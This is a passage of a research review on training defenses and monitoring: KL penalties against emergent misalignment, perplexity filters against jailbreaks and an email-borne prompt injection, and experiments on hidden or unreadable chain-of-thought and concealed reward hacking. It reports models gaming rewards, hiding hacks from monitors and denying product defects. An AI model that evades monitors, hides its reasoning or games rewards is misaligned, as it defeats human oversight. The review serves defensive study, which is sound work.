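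| Training topic | General questions, no penalty | General questions, KL penalty | Training topic, no penalty | Training topic, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 51.6% | 25.7% |
| Law | 25.3% | 2.2% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
| Medicine | 19.8% | 1.6% | 51.7% | 35.8% |
| Security | 26.3% | 2.0% | 16.8% | 6.6% |

The KL penalty removed more than 90% of the broad misalignment for every topic and made incoherent answers to general questions rarer. It also held back learning of the training task. This is desirable when the task is harmful, but the penalty holds back useful learning too. In a test where the researchers swapped the meanings of arithmetic symbols, the model reached 30% to 38% accuracy with ordinary fine-tuning, but only 0% or 1% with the KL penalty.

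The penalty reduced performance less on more realistic tasks. On questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, the model scored 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it. In a small reinforcement learning test on school mathematics, the penalty lowered accuracy from 90.7% to 87.7%. Most of these results come from single runs, so small differences may be noise.

Kaczér and colleagues got the best overall results by using likelihood to choose training data. From a general collection of harmless answers, they selected those to which deliberately misaligned models assigned much lower likelihood than the original model did, and removed refusals. Mixing in 5% of this data reduced broad misalignment by 94.3% on average, and the model could still learn the narrow tasks. This method also avoided the failure on swapped symbols, but the model's answers to general questions were less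 coherent than with the KL penalty.

The penalty protects only the training runs that use it. Kaczér and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues, who found that a little training without the penalty was enough for misalignment to spread.

There is less evidence on misalignment that grows out of reward hacking. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, used open models to reproduce an Anthropic experiment. The models learned to hack rewards consistently, but severe misalignment appeared in only some evaluations, which makes it difficult to test a defense.

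### Where training and the proofs disagree

Kwa and colleagues measured light-tailed errors, which makes overoptimization harder to explain, because such errors should not cause it if they are independent of the true reward. Gao and colleagues derive a similar result for normally distributed rewards and noise, but point out that it contradicts their own curves, in which the gold score eventually falls. The most likely explanation is that error and true reward are dependent, as Kwa and colleagues suspect. Kwa and colleagues can't rule out that OpenAI's reward models, unlike the open ones, had heavy-tailed errors, but quality also declined with other proxies and with DPO. If dependence is the cause, developers can't determine whether a reward model is safe to optimize by checking it for heavy tails.

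The formula for the optimum also doesn't explain why reference resets would help. It describes the result of training that reaches the optimum, but the reset experiments show that the path training takes can affect the quality of the result.

None of the experiments produced a penalty weight that developers could use in general. A weight of 0.1 had no visible effect on reward hacking against the Qwen3-14B judge, but in Kaczér and colleagues' supervised training it prevented the model from learning swapped symbols. The two objectives have different scales, so the weights are not directly comparable. Developers have to tune the weight for each task, using a measure of quality more reliable than the proxy.

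The experiments also don't test the most serious risks. They measure average quality or fairly common failures, while the proofs raise the most concern about events that the reference model almost never produces, such as one answer in a million. A policy could perform well on all these tests and still have become thousands of times more likely to do something disastrous.

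## Tests of perplexity filters against adversarial prompts

Researchers proposed perplexity filters in 2023 in response to GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), a published program that searches for strings that attackers add to harmful requests.

The search favors strings that make the model more likely to comply. Its score does not reward grammar or sense, and by the counting bound given earlier, only a tiny fraction of strings have low perplexity. The search therefore nearly always ends in gibberish, typically a jumble of word fragments, brackets and bits of code. The reference model assigns low probability to most tokens in such a string, so a perplexity filter can easily flag it.

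### Whole prompts and windows

A filter that scores the whole prompt at once can miss an adversarial string in a long prompt, because of the averaging described earlier. Suppose a prompt has 180 ordinary tokens with a surprise of 3 nats each, followed by 20 adversarial tokens at 10 nats each. The total is 740 nats, or 3.7 per token, so the perplexity is about 40, compared with about 20 for the ordinary tokens alone. Many harmless prompts score 40, so a threshold low enough to catch this attack would also reject them.

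If a filter scores the prompt in ten-token windows, a window inside the adversarial string averages 10 nats per token, so its perplexity is about 22,000 however long the rest of the prompt is.

The position of the windows matters for short strings. If the filter cuts the prompt into fixed chunks of ten tokens, a ten-token adversarial string may be split evenly between two chunks. Each chunk then averages 6.5 nats per token, for a perplexity of about 665. A window that slides one token at a time avoids this because one of its positions covers exactly the adversarial string.

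Windows also create more chances for a false alarm. A 200-token prompt contains 20 ten-token windows. If each ordinary window had a 0.5% chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others, the filter would reject 9.5% of such prompts. Perplexity also varies more across short windows than across whole prompts, since one unusual name or web address can sharply raise the perplexity of ten tokens. A developer can raise the threshold, but then adversarial strings with only moderately high perplexity will pass.

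### The 2023 tests

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of 1,407 prompts generated by GCG and about 175,000 ordinary prompts from public datasets. Nearly 90% of the GCG prompts had a perplexity above 1,000. All of them were above 200 except those that still ended in GCG's starting string of twenty exclamation marks. These prompts failed as attacks, and their perplexity was below 18 because repetition is easy to predict.

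The ordinary prompts were a bigger problem because some had perplexities ten times as high as the attacks. Many of these were very short, such as a reply from the middle of a conversation, which GPT-2 scored without the rest of the conversation.

Alon and Kamfonas trained a small classifier on two features, perplexity and length. A GCG prompt contains a complete request plus the added string, so high perplexity is much more suspicious in a prompt of that length than in a single word. They compared methods by F2, a score that penalizes both missed attacks and false alarms but gives more weight to misses. The best simple perplexity threshold, about 1,000, scored 87.2%, and the classifier scored 94.2%.

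The classifier caught 355 of the 359 working GCG prompts in the test set, and the published scores imply only about one false alarm among roughly 26,000 ordinary prompts. It caught none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do something it was trained to refuse). These jailbreaks were in fluent English, and their perplexities were similar to those of ordinary text.

Jain and colleagues also tested attackers who know about the filter. Against unmodified GCG prompts, the windowed filter caught every prompt on all five models, and the whole-prompt filter missed 1% on one model. They then changed the attack to also favor low perplexity. At one setting, nearly all the resulting prompts passed the whole-prompt filter and 20% passed the windowed filter. But adding the adversarial string then worked about as well as sending the harmful request alone, so the search could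 not achieve both low perplexity and a more effective attack.

Another version of the attack succeeded 52% of the time and passed the windowed filter 32% of the time, which gives less reason for confidence. Without the attack, the harmful requests succeeded 5% of the time on Vicuna and 31% on Guanaco, the two models used to build it. If success and evasion were independent, about one attempt in six would achieve both. They probably aren't, since more fluent attacks tended to be less effective, but an attacker can keep trying. Jain and colleagues thought the filter was strong because the text-search methods available in 2023 were weak, and warned that those methods might improve quickly.

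False alarms were a more immediate problem. On average, the whole-prompt filter flagged 6.3% of ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, a standard test set, and the windowed filter flagged 8.9%. The windowed rate ranged from 2.5% to 16.2% depending on which model computed the perplexity. Jain and colleagues considered it untenable to reject about one in ten ordinary prompts. The rates may be high partly because they set the threshold using plainly worded harmful requests, which are less varied than what people ask an assistant.

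A model that classifies text by its meaning wrongly flags fewer of the same prompts than a perplexity filter does. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) reports that Llama Guard, a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe, flagged 11 of the 805 AlpacaEval prompts, or 1.4%.

### Attacks in ordinary language

Perplexity filters gave attackers a reason to write fluent prompts. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) describes low perplexity as a de facto constraint on attacks that many jailbreak methods already satisfy. The paper also notes that perplexities from different language models are not comparable, so a threshold of 1,000 under GPT-2 is little help in setting one for another model.

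In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google researchers tested a perplexity filter on a related problem, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an assistant retrieves for the user. The attacker's text was in an email and tried to make the assistant send out the user's passport number. The researchers set the perplexity threshold so that the filter would flag 1% of harmless emails. They also tested self-reflection, in which the model reads the material and decides whether it contains an injection. The table shows the percentage of attacks that each defense detected.

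| Attack | Kind of text | Perplexity, Gemini 1.5 Flash | Self-reflection, Flash | Perplexity, Gemini 1.5 Pro | Self-reflection, Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Search | Gibberish | 75% | 68.6% | 68.75% | 100% |
| Actor Critic | Readable | 0% | 65.1% | 0% | 100% |
| TAP | Readable | 0% | 88.4% | 0% | 98.7% |

Self-reflection had a false alarm rate of 0% on Flash and 2% on Pro. The perplexity filter slightly outperformed it on gibberish attacks with the weaker model, but caught no readable attacks with either model. None of the attackers had adapted to the defenses, so the filter missed the readable attacks even though no one was trying to evade it. The researchers also tried several window sizes and got the best results with 20 tokens. At that size, the filter caught 81% of attacks with no false alarms and 90.5% with a false alarm rate of 0.5%.

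Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison in *DecipherGuard* with 18,790 jailbreak prompts, made by applying ten known techniques to the same harmful requests. The perplexity filter stopped 28.7% of them, compared with 39.2% for OpenAI's moderation service and 57.5% for Llama Guard. Prompts from the three techniques that encode the request or translate it into Zulu make up 30% of the total and may account for most of what the perplexity filter caught.

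That study also suggests that a false-alarm rate may not carry over from one set of prompts to another. Yang and colleagues chose a threshold of 106 by a procedure that aims to flag about 1% of safe prompts. Their overall score for the filter, the square root of the product of the detection rate and the share of safe prompts that pass, was 45.8%. If the detection rate is the same 28.7%, the filter must have flagged about 27% of the safe prompts in the test. The calibration guarantee described earlier holds only when new prompts come from the same source as the calibration prompts, and a gap this large would clearly show that it failed here.

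The most direct test of fluent attacks is an August 2026 audit of defenses that inspect or alter prompts. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) collected 100 natural-language jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources and tried them on six open-weight models of 14 to 35 billion parameters. They predicted in advance how each defense would fail if its central assumption did not hold. For the perplexity filter, they predicted that almost no prompts would exceed the threshold.

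In their audit, Pratap and colleagues ran the filter at five thresholds with a ten-token window, producing 3,000 records. The filter detected no attacks by perplexity and flagged none of the 346 records in which the jailbreak succeeded. They call this "a deployment failure rather than a design failure" because, in their view, the filter works against the attacks it was built for and operators are wrong to rely on it for others. Alon and Kamfonas had already reported the same limit in 2023, so the audit mainly confirms it on newer models and a wider collection of prompts.

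The 3,000 records contain only 100 distinct prompts, each repeated for all 30 combinations of model and threshold, so they are weaker evidence than 3,000 independent prompts would be. If the 100 prompts were a random sample of public jailbreaks, zero detections would still be compatible with a detection rate of up to 3%. That rate would still be too low for the filter to be useful, but it is higher than the limit that zero detections in 3,000 independent prompts would give.

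Pratap and colleagues also argue that no threshold would help, because the jailbreaks score below the average harmless prompt, so any threshold low enough to catch them would reject most ordinary traffic. This is plausible for fluent text, but they did not measure how often this filter rejects harmless prompts.

Compliance depended much more on the model than on the filter. Without any defense, four of the six models refused all 100 prompts, while Phi-4 complied with 24 and Granite 4.1 with 56. With the perplexity filter, Granite still complied 52% of the time. Gemma 4's jailbreak rate rose from 0% to 5%, which the filter can hardly have caused, since it can only block prompts. The rise presumably reflects variation between runs, so other differences of this size in the study may also be noise.

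Other defenses did little better. Four methods that reword, scramble or delete parts of the prompt changed the average attack success rate from 13.3% to between 10.7% and 16.0%. Fluent jailbreaks are therefore a problem for this whole family of defenses, not just perplexity filters.

### Who gets flagged by mistake

Perplexity filters raise false alarms for some users more often than for others. Alon and Kamfonas found high perplexities in harmless prompts that contained code, mathematics, misspelled English or words from other languages. The Gemini researchers add web addresses to the list and doubt that one threshold can suit every topic. A programmer pasting an error message, a person with dyslexia and someone writing in Faroese are more likely to trigger the filter than someone asking for a recipe in standard English.

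When a perplexity filter wrongly flags ordinary text in a less common language, the reference model is usually the cause. Many filters use GPT-2 because it is small and needs little compute. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), which uses perplexity to detect machine-written text rather than adversarial prompts, found that GPT-2 performed worse on multilingual text than a model with more varied training data. The paper attributes this to GPT-2's heavily English training, which makes its probabilities for other languages less accurate and less stable. An ordinary sentence can then have high perplexity because the model was trained on little text in that language.

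An average false-alarm rate can hide a much higher rate for one group of users. Suppose 1% of users write in a language where the filter flags 80% of prompts, and it flags 0.2% of everyone else's. The overall false-alarm rate is about 1%, which sounds acceptable, but the service is almost useless to the first group. To notice this, a developer would have to measure false alarms separately for each language and type of content. A reference model trained on more languages should help, though it would also assign higher probability to foreign words in an attack string.

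False alarms also matter because most real use is harmless, a point *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) makes about safety filters in general. If one prompt in a thousand is a gibberish attack and the filter catches all of them, it also flags about 63 harmless prompts per attack at a false-alarm rate of 6.3%, and about ten at 1%. Rejecting all flagged prompts is hard to justify at those ratios, but sending them to a slower and more accurate check may be reasonable.

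### A cheap first check

Current defenses mostly use perplexity in that limited role. *Broken-Token* (2025) describes it as the classical way to check whether a prompt looks normal, and lists it alongside language-model classifiers, which assess the request itself. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails tutorial, *Use Jailbreak Detection Heuristics*, recommends perplexity checks as a fast, low-compute alternative to having a language model examine every prompt.

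NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*, the software's documentation, describes one rule that computes the perplexity of the beginning and end of any prompt longer than twenty words, and blocks the prompt if either exceeds about 1,846. Checking only the ends reduces how much ordinary text dilutes the score, since GCG strings usually come before or after the request. The rule caught 49 of 50 GCG-style attacks and wrongly flagged 0.04% of harmless prompts.

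NVIDIA set the threshold at the second-lowest perplexity among those same 50 attacks, so the rule was bound to catch about 49 of them. The false-alarm rate is more informative than the detection figure, and is far below the rates in Jain and colleagues' tests. However, according to the documentation, the rule is meant only for English and will produce significantly more false alarms on other languages and on code, though NVIDIA gives no figures for either.

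A separate rule in the same software instead flags long, predictable prompts. It divides a prompt's length by its perplexity and blocks the prompt if the result is too high. Hand-written jailbreaks often trigger the rule because they set up an elaborate scenario in fluent prose. At the default setting, it detects 31.2% of jailbreaks and flags 7.4% of harmless prompts. Many of the false alarms were prompts that resembled the standing instructions developers write for assistants. Low perplexity can therefore carry some information too, although long, fluent text is a poor sign of bad intent.

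The checks take about 115 milliseconds on a graphics processor in the type of setup NVIDIA recommends, and about two seconds on an ordinary processor. They could add almost no time if the assistant's own model supplies the probabilities, since it computes them anyway while processing the prompt. If the software cannot reach the detector, it lets the request through and logs the failure without notifying the application that called it. An operator who doesn't monitor the log could lose the protection without noticing.

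Perplexity filters can catch some adversarial prompts that classifiers miss. In Yang and colleagues' tests, Llama Guard caught only 2.6% of requests encoded in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, and 4.8% of those in a simple letter-shifting cipher. It was trained on plain English, so it couldn't recognize the encoded requests. A perplexity filter might catch such prompts because their text is unusual, but a tool that decodes them first did better. Combined with further training on jailbreaks, it raised detection to 98.7% for Base64 and 84.9% for the cipher.

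An extra layer of defense adds little if attackers can avoid it. Suppose a perplexity filter catches 98% of gibberish attacks, and a classifier independently catches 90% of all attacks. Together they stop 99.8% of the gibberish. An attacker who writes in fluent English faces only the classifier and gets through 10% of the time, the same as with no filter. The filter still blocks an easy, automated method of attack and reduces the classifier's workload, but a developer who tested the pair only on gibberish would underestimate the success rate of fluent attacks by a factor of fifty.

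## Experiments on keeping written reasoning readable

A perplexity filter checks text that someone else wrote, but a model writes its own chain of thought, so training can make it more or less readable. Reinforcement learning usually rewards only the final answer, so the reasoning may drift from ordinary language until nobody can use it to monitor the model. There are already signs of this. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* found that three open models, including DeepSeek's R1, often mixed nonsensical phrases and random words into their reasoning and then gave coherent answers.

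A fluency penalty is meant to prevent this, but few experiments have based one on the reference model's likelihood. Most of the studies below used a cruder language check or used another language model to judge or continue the reasoning, so they are only indirect evidence about likelihood penalties.

### Why reasoning could drift

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, define drift as KL(people ‖ policy), where each distribution covers both the reasoning and the answer. They prove that training on final answers alone puts no upper limit on drift, because a policy can rewrite its reasoning in any way and keep its reward as long as its answers stay as good. Supervised fine-tuning on worked examples does limit drift, because a policy that drifted too far would give the examples too low a probability. The theorem describes what training permits, but Sullivan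 and Koller acknowledge that reinforcement learning often finds solutions close to the starting model.

They also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a policy can reach, and conclude that developers will have to accept growing drift as models improve. The theorem probably does not support this conclusion. Suppose people answer a question correctly half the time. By their definition, a policy that is wrong once in a thousand attempts has a drift of at least 2.8 nats, and one that is wrong once in a million has at least 6.2. A policy that is never wrong has infinite drift, because it never gives the wrong answers that people sometimes give. The KL penalty measures divergence in the other direction. By that measure, a policy that writes only the correct half of what people write has a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and a person might have written any of its reasoning.

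Sullivan and Koller reply that answers cannot improve much on problems people usually get wrong unless the reasoning changes too. If the reasoning stayed the same, wrong arguments would now lead to right answers, so their meaning would have changed. This is a reasonable point about very hard problems, but it doesn't show how far the reasoning must drift to reach a useful level of accuracy. They have not yet tested this theorem experimentally.

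Their experiments concern a different claim, that drift appears when a task is new to the model. They trained three base models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters (Llama, Gemma and Qwen) on school mathematics problems, using either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning. To measure legibility, they gave three other small models part of the reasoning, without the question, and asked them to guess the answer it led to. For Llama and Gemma, reasoning from reinforcement learning was harder to follow than reasoning from fine-tuning, even between checkpoints with similar accuracy. There was almost no difference for Qwen, which could already solve many of the problems before training. About two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop after giving an answer.

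Models from separate reinforcement learning runs of Llama and Gemma also had more trouble following one another's reasoning than models from separate fine-tuning runs did, so a model with the same training may not make a good monitor. The measure is indirect, though, because plain English reasoning that reaches its result late would also score badly. The drift was also mild, and Sullivan and Koller say it was much less severe than the illegible passages found in some frontier models.

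### Penalties on drift

In an early experiment, *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019), software agents earned rewards for communicating successfully in a translation game. Their messages drifted away from natural language. Adding a language model's log-likelihood to the reward reduced the drift somewhat, but the messages still did not keep their original meaning. The agents also overused common grammatical words, much as the likelihood-trained models in the first section produced predictable text. Tying the messages to images preserved natural word frequencies better.

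DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a version of its R1 model trained by reinforcement learning without worked examples, switched between English and Chinese in its reasoning. For R1, released in 2025, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward based on the share of words in the target language. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced performance. Sullivan and Koller cite this as evidence for their theorem, though they point out that bilingual people mix languages, so it isn't clear that mixing counts as drift. The reward is a weak fluency penalty because it favors nonsense written entirely in English over a sound English argument that includes a useful Chinese term.

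Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) tested a KL term for a different purpose in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*. They trained 3-billion-parameter models by rewarding reasoning that made a known good answer more probable. The likelihood in the title is the probability that the model being trained assigns to that answer. When the answers were long, as with proofs, the reasoning almost disappeared. Llama's shrank from 474 tokens to 9, including formatting.

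Those runs had no KL term. When Kwiatkowski and colleagues added one and raised its weight, the reasoning stayed longer, presumably because the original model would rarely have stopped after a few words. But the known answers were less probable than in the runs where the reasoning had collapsed. A direct penalty on short reasoning had the same drawback. Before training, the models gave a correct answer a higher probability straight after the question than after their own reasoning, so the KL term was preserving text that made the answer harder to predict. Kwiatkowski and colleagues measured only the length of the reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show whether a KL term keeps it legible.

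Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of that in *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on competition mathematics and measured legibility by how unlikely the trained model's reasoning was, on average, under the frozen original model. They compared ordinary training, training with a KL penalty at two strengths, and their own method, tandem training.

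| Training | Problems solved within four attempts | Surprise per token (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| No KL penalty, best checkpoint | 55.6% | 0.129 |
| No KL penalty, earlier checkpoint | 53.1% | 0.114 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.001 | 55.2% | 0.131 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 50.2% | 0.114 |
| Tandem training | 54.9% | 0.118 |

The weak penalty did not make the reasoning more predictable. The strong one did, but it lowered accuracy by more than five percentage points. An earlier checkpoint from the run without a penalty produced equally predictable reasoning and solved more problems, although the margins of error on accuracy are about two points each. This resembles Gao and colleagues' finding that stopping early worked as well as a KL penalty.

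In tandem training, a coin flip at each new word decides whether the trained model or its frozen original writes it. The software scores the finished answer and updates the trained model only on its own words. This favors reasoning that the weaker partner can continue. When the two models later took turns writing whole steps, the pair was 99.8% as accurate as the tandem-trained model alone, compared with 94.3% after ordinary training. Jiao and colleagues caution that the partner might sometimes succeed without understanding the reasoning, for instance by correcting errors or solving part of the problem independently.

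Dull text can also have low surprise, so they subtracted the trained model's own surprise at its reasoning, which turns the measure into a KL divergence by the identity in the first section. With this correction, tandem training's advantage over ordinary training grew. But even the ordinary run had a surprise of only 0.129 nats per token, a perplexity of 1.14. The frozen model could predict nearly every word, so the experiments didn't test any of these methods against the kind of drift that people worry about.

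### How hard it is to reason unreadably

A fluency penalty is less useful if models rarely discover reasoning that is both useful and unreadable. *Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty*, a forum post, describes a deliberate attempt to produce such reasoning. The researcher rewarded Qwen2.5-1.5B for solving mathematics problems and for writing reasoning that did not look like human mathematics. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, scored how unreadable the reasoning was. The longest runs lasted about 4,000 steps and generated roughly a billion tokens.

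The model never learned to solve problems through unreadable reasoning. A weak judge rated its reasoning as highly unreadable even though the part that solved the problem was in plain language. When the judge was stricter, the model wrote unreadable filler that was nearly the same for every problem. Its accuracy then stayed close to that of a model that answers without reasoning, and far below what it could achieve with readable reasoning, even after ten times the training it had needed to get high ratings from the weak judge.

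The researcher recommends taking this negative result with "a big grain of salt". The model was small, the post reports only training scores, and the researcher did not search thoroughly for better training settings. One commenter predicted that a model would need to be ten to a thousand times larger to develop such reasoning. The negative result is also consistent with Sullivan and Koller's results. The reasoning of their equally small models became somewhat harder to follow on new tasks, but did not become completely unreadable.

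Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, distinguish three abilities: passing on information the model already has by hiding it in innocent-looking text, reasoning in a visibly unreadable code, and carrying out a calculation step by step in text that appears to be about something else, which they call steganographic reasoning. Only the third would let a model reason in a chain of thought that looked normal throughout. They tested these abilities in the models' answers, with chain of thought switched off, so that failures would not just reflect poor control over the chain of thought.

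In Schulz and colleagues' main reinforcement learning test, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had to track a value that could change at each of five steps. It learned to reason in an open code almost at once, and to hide given messages within about a hundred training steps. Its hidden reasoning reached only 69% accuracy after 760 training steps, where guessing would give 50%. A model that got the first two values right and guessed the other three would score 70%, and Qwen did roughly this. Schulz and colleagues saw the same pattern in models given only instructions and examples. They think the models work out the first few values internally and then write them down, without using the hidden text to calculate the next ones.

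Supervised fine-tuning on correct examples taught some models to reason in hidden form, but it took 2.4 to 20 times as many training steps as hiding messages, and several combinations of model and task never worked. The main exception was a packing problem, whose answers contain many arbitrary choices. The same Qwen model learned hidden reasoning perfectly on this problem within about twenty reinforcement learning steps. It failed when only the final result earned a reward, but a model with 397 billion parameters succeeded by step 30. With no training, GPT-5.5 reached 92% accuracy using hidden reasoning, compared with 46% without written reasoning, though eight other models failed.

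This gives some support to a fluency penalty. Reasoning in an open code is easy to learn, at least for simple calculations, but a reference model would assign it low probability. Hidden reasoning is much harder to learn in most settings. A penalty could therefore discourage the easier method and leave the harder one. But the packing problem shows that the difficulty of hidden reasoning depends on the task, and the result with the larger model suggests that it will probably fall as models improve.

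### Readable reasoning that leaves out the hack

Even without using a code, a model can write clear, relevant reasoning that is useless to a monitor because it gives no warning of what the model will do next. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, found that a flawed reward on the output can cause this without any pressure on the reasoning.

Each model was trained twice, once with a reward that matched the instructions and once with a flawed reward that favored something else. In one task, the instructions set a word limit, but the flawed reward went only to answers that exceeded it. In another, the model scored two responses that people liked equally, and the flawed reward favored the one from Google's Gemini. In the third, the flawed reward went to programs that passed some tests but failed others. Across three open models, training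 on the flawed rewards produced hacks in 87% of answers on average, compared with 5% after training on the correct rewards.

A monitor that read the instructions and the reasoning, but not the answer, flagged only 18% of the hacks on average. In the length task, a model could reason about keeping within the limit and then write three times the allowed number of words. A monitor that saw the answer could catch this by counting the words, so the experiment tests only how informative the reasoning is. The rewards were also unusually blunt, since models earned them by openly disobeying the instructions. Real mistakes in rewards are often subtler, and it isn't clear whether reasoning would reveal more or less about them.

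Reference likelihood is little help here. Given a prompt with a word limit, an ordinary model would be expected to write reasoning about how to meet it, so a KL penalty on the reasoning would not discourage this. The penalty might also penalize a more candid explanation more heavily, since few models would normally begin by writing a plan to ignore the limit.

Yan and Hewitt give the model a reason to mention the reward by describing it in the prompt. They collect answers that earned different scores during training and ask a language model to describe what the reward seems to favor. They test several descriptions by adding each to an untrained model's prompt, and keep the one that raises its reward the most. Training then continues with that description in the prompt. This improved two measures of monitorability by 24 and 42 percentage points on average. On the scoring task, the model began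 to state openly in its reasoning that it was favoring Gemini. The method does not require knowing the hack in advance, but the description must be accurate, and a subtler flaw in the reward would presumably be harder to infer.

A model trained against a monitor can keep the bad behavior and stop mentioning it. The next section covers a case in which Google accidentally penalized reasoning. Avoiding direct pressure on the chain of thought is not enough to keep it informative, because pressure on outputs can also affect it. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Hadida and colleagues in which supervising only the outputs made reasoning less open, even on tasks outside the training set.

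### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

Anwar and colleagues try to restore this information with a separate stage of training. They reward reasoning for how much it reveals about the output, beyond what the prompt already reveals. The technical name for this quantity is conditional mutual information. For each prompt x, the model writes several chains of thought, each followed by an output. If chain of thought z led to output o, its reward is

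[log π(o | x, z) − log(average probability of o after all the chains of thought for x)] / length of o.

Suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain of thought and 0.1 after each of three others. The average over all four is 0.275, so the reward before dividing by length is ln(0.8/0.275), or about 1.07 nats. If the output were equally probable after all four, the reward would be zero, because knowing which chain of thought preceded the output would not help a reader predict it.

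The method needs no monitor and no labels for bad behavior, so it helps with problems nobody has anticipated and gives the model no particular monitor to evade. To concentrate on the least informative reasoning, Anwar and colleagues also cap the rewards within each group at the 75th percentile, so the model gains nothing by improving reasoning already among the most informative.

However, mutual information does not depend on what the words mean. For example, a coding model might write an honest plan half the time and a plan to cheat the other half, and follow its plan 90% of the time. If training then made it do the opposite of its plan 90% of the time, the mutual information between plan and code would stay the same. Someone who knew about the reversal could predict the code as well as before, but a monitor that took the plans at face value would be wrong 90% of the time.

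Limiting changes to the overall distribution of outputs would not prevent this. The model cheats in half its answers both before and after the reversal, so its output distribution is unchanged, and any KL or chi-squared penalty on outputs alone would be zero. The overall distribution is an average over every chain of thought the model might write, so changes in the outputs that follow individual chains can cancel out. Computing that average is also impractical because there are too many possible chains of thought.

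Anwar and colleagues therefore constrain the output given the reasoning. They limit the chi-squared divergence between the trained model's and the reference model's probabilities for the output, after both have read the same prompt and reasoning. In the coding example, the reversal has a divergence of 7.1. Their main coding experiment used a limit of 0.4. If the reference model cheats after 10% of honest plans, and the change affects all honest plans equally, that limit allows the rate to rise only to 29%. The limit applies to the average divergence, so it could still allow a larger change after rare reasoning.

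This objective depends only on what the reference model would output when given the reasoning, whereas a fluency penalty depends on how probable the reasoning itself is. Strange reasoning is allowed if the frozen model would still reach roughly the same conclusion from it. Tandem training relies on a similar idea, since its frozen partner has to continue the reasoning.

The constraint also lets the model change how often it writes each kind of reasoning, so its behavior can change too. A model that used to hide its cheating might start to describe it openly, which Anwar and colleagues call revelation. Or it might switch to honest reasoning followed by correct code, which they call replacement. The objective does not favor either outcome, so the result depends on which combinations of reasoning and output the starting model already tends to produce.

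### Recovering from concealed hacking

For their main test, Anwar and colleagues created a model that concealed its hacks. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to pass a set of visible programming tests without triggering a monitor that read its reasoning. They counted a program as a hack if it passed the visible tests but failed the full set. They chose the model that hacked most often out of three trained this way, then trained it with the mutual-information reward, with and without the constraint. Neither version rewarded correct programs. The table shows average results on 192 new problems, with four answers to each.

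| Model | Hacks | Correct programs | Hacks the monitor flagged | False alarms on other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Mutual information only | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| With the constraint | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

Without the constraint, the monitor caught a larger share of the hacks but raised five times as many false alarms. With all runs pooled, 23% of its flags were for real hacks, compared with 77% with the constraint. However, undetected hacks made up 17% of the constrained models' answers, compared with 5% for the unconstrained models and 85% before the new training. The unconstrained models mostly avoided hacking by writing programs that failed even the visible tests, so they were safer in this respect but much less useful.

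The runs without the constraint also varied more. Their rate of correct programs had a standard error of 12 percentage points over three runs, compared with 1.6 points over five runs with the constraint. The results also depended on the size of the budget. At 0.2, the monitor flagged 26.6% of hacks, with 4.3% false alarms. At 0.5, it flagged 40.5%, but false alarms rose to 14.9% and correct programs fell to 30.4%. Anwar and colleagues chose 0.4 from measurements made during training, before running the final test, which makes the result more credible. A developer would still have to find a suitable budget for each new task.

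To learn what had changed, the researchers had the original hacking model write programs from the constrained models' reasoning. It solved 47.6% of the problems this way, compared with 48.2% for the constrained models themselves and 12% when it used its own reasoning. The hacking model could therefore already turn good reasoning into correct code, and the new training mainly taught it to write such reasoning, which is a case of replacement. The remaining hacks were also easier to detect, which suggests some revelation too.

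The same test leaves some doubt about why the constraint helped. If the unconstrained models had developed a private code, the original model should have gotten very different results from their reasoning than they did. It solved 25.9% of problems using that reasoning, while the unconstrained models solved 22.4%, a difference well within the variation between runs. The reasoning was worse whichever model used it to write the program. So the experiment shows that the constraint made training more useful and more consistent, but not that it prevented a private code.

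### Other tests of the conditional constraint

A second experiment used a simulated customer-support agent built on GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model. Earlier training on invented documents had taught it to deny known product defects and to be less open about this in its reasoning. After the new training with the constraint, denials fell from 55.6% to 24.5% of the cases with a defect, and the share of deceptive answers that a monitor caught rose from 39.5% to 93.1%. Denials varied widely between runs, with a standard error of 11 points. Training without the constraint eliminated denials. The constraint held back this improvement because it keeps the model close to what the reference model does after a given chain of thought, and the reference model in this experiment was deceptive.

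The method also helped when training had made reasoning too short. Anwar and colleagues penalized long answers from GPT-OSS-120B until its reasoning on difficult science questions was less than a third of its original length. A language model scored how easy the reasoning was to follow and how much of the necessary argument it contained, and the average score fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Training with the method then recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length. Accuracy, which had fallen from 50.4% to 44.3%, recovered to 46.6%.

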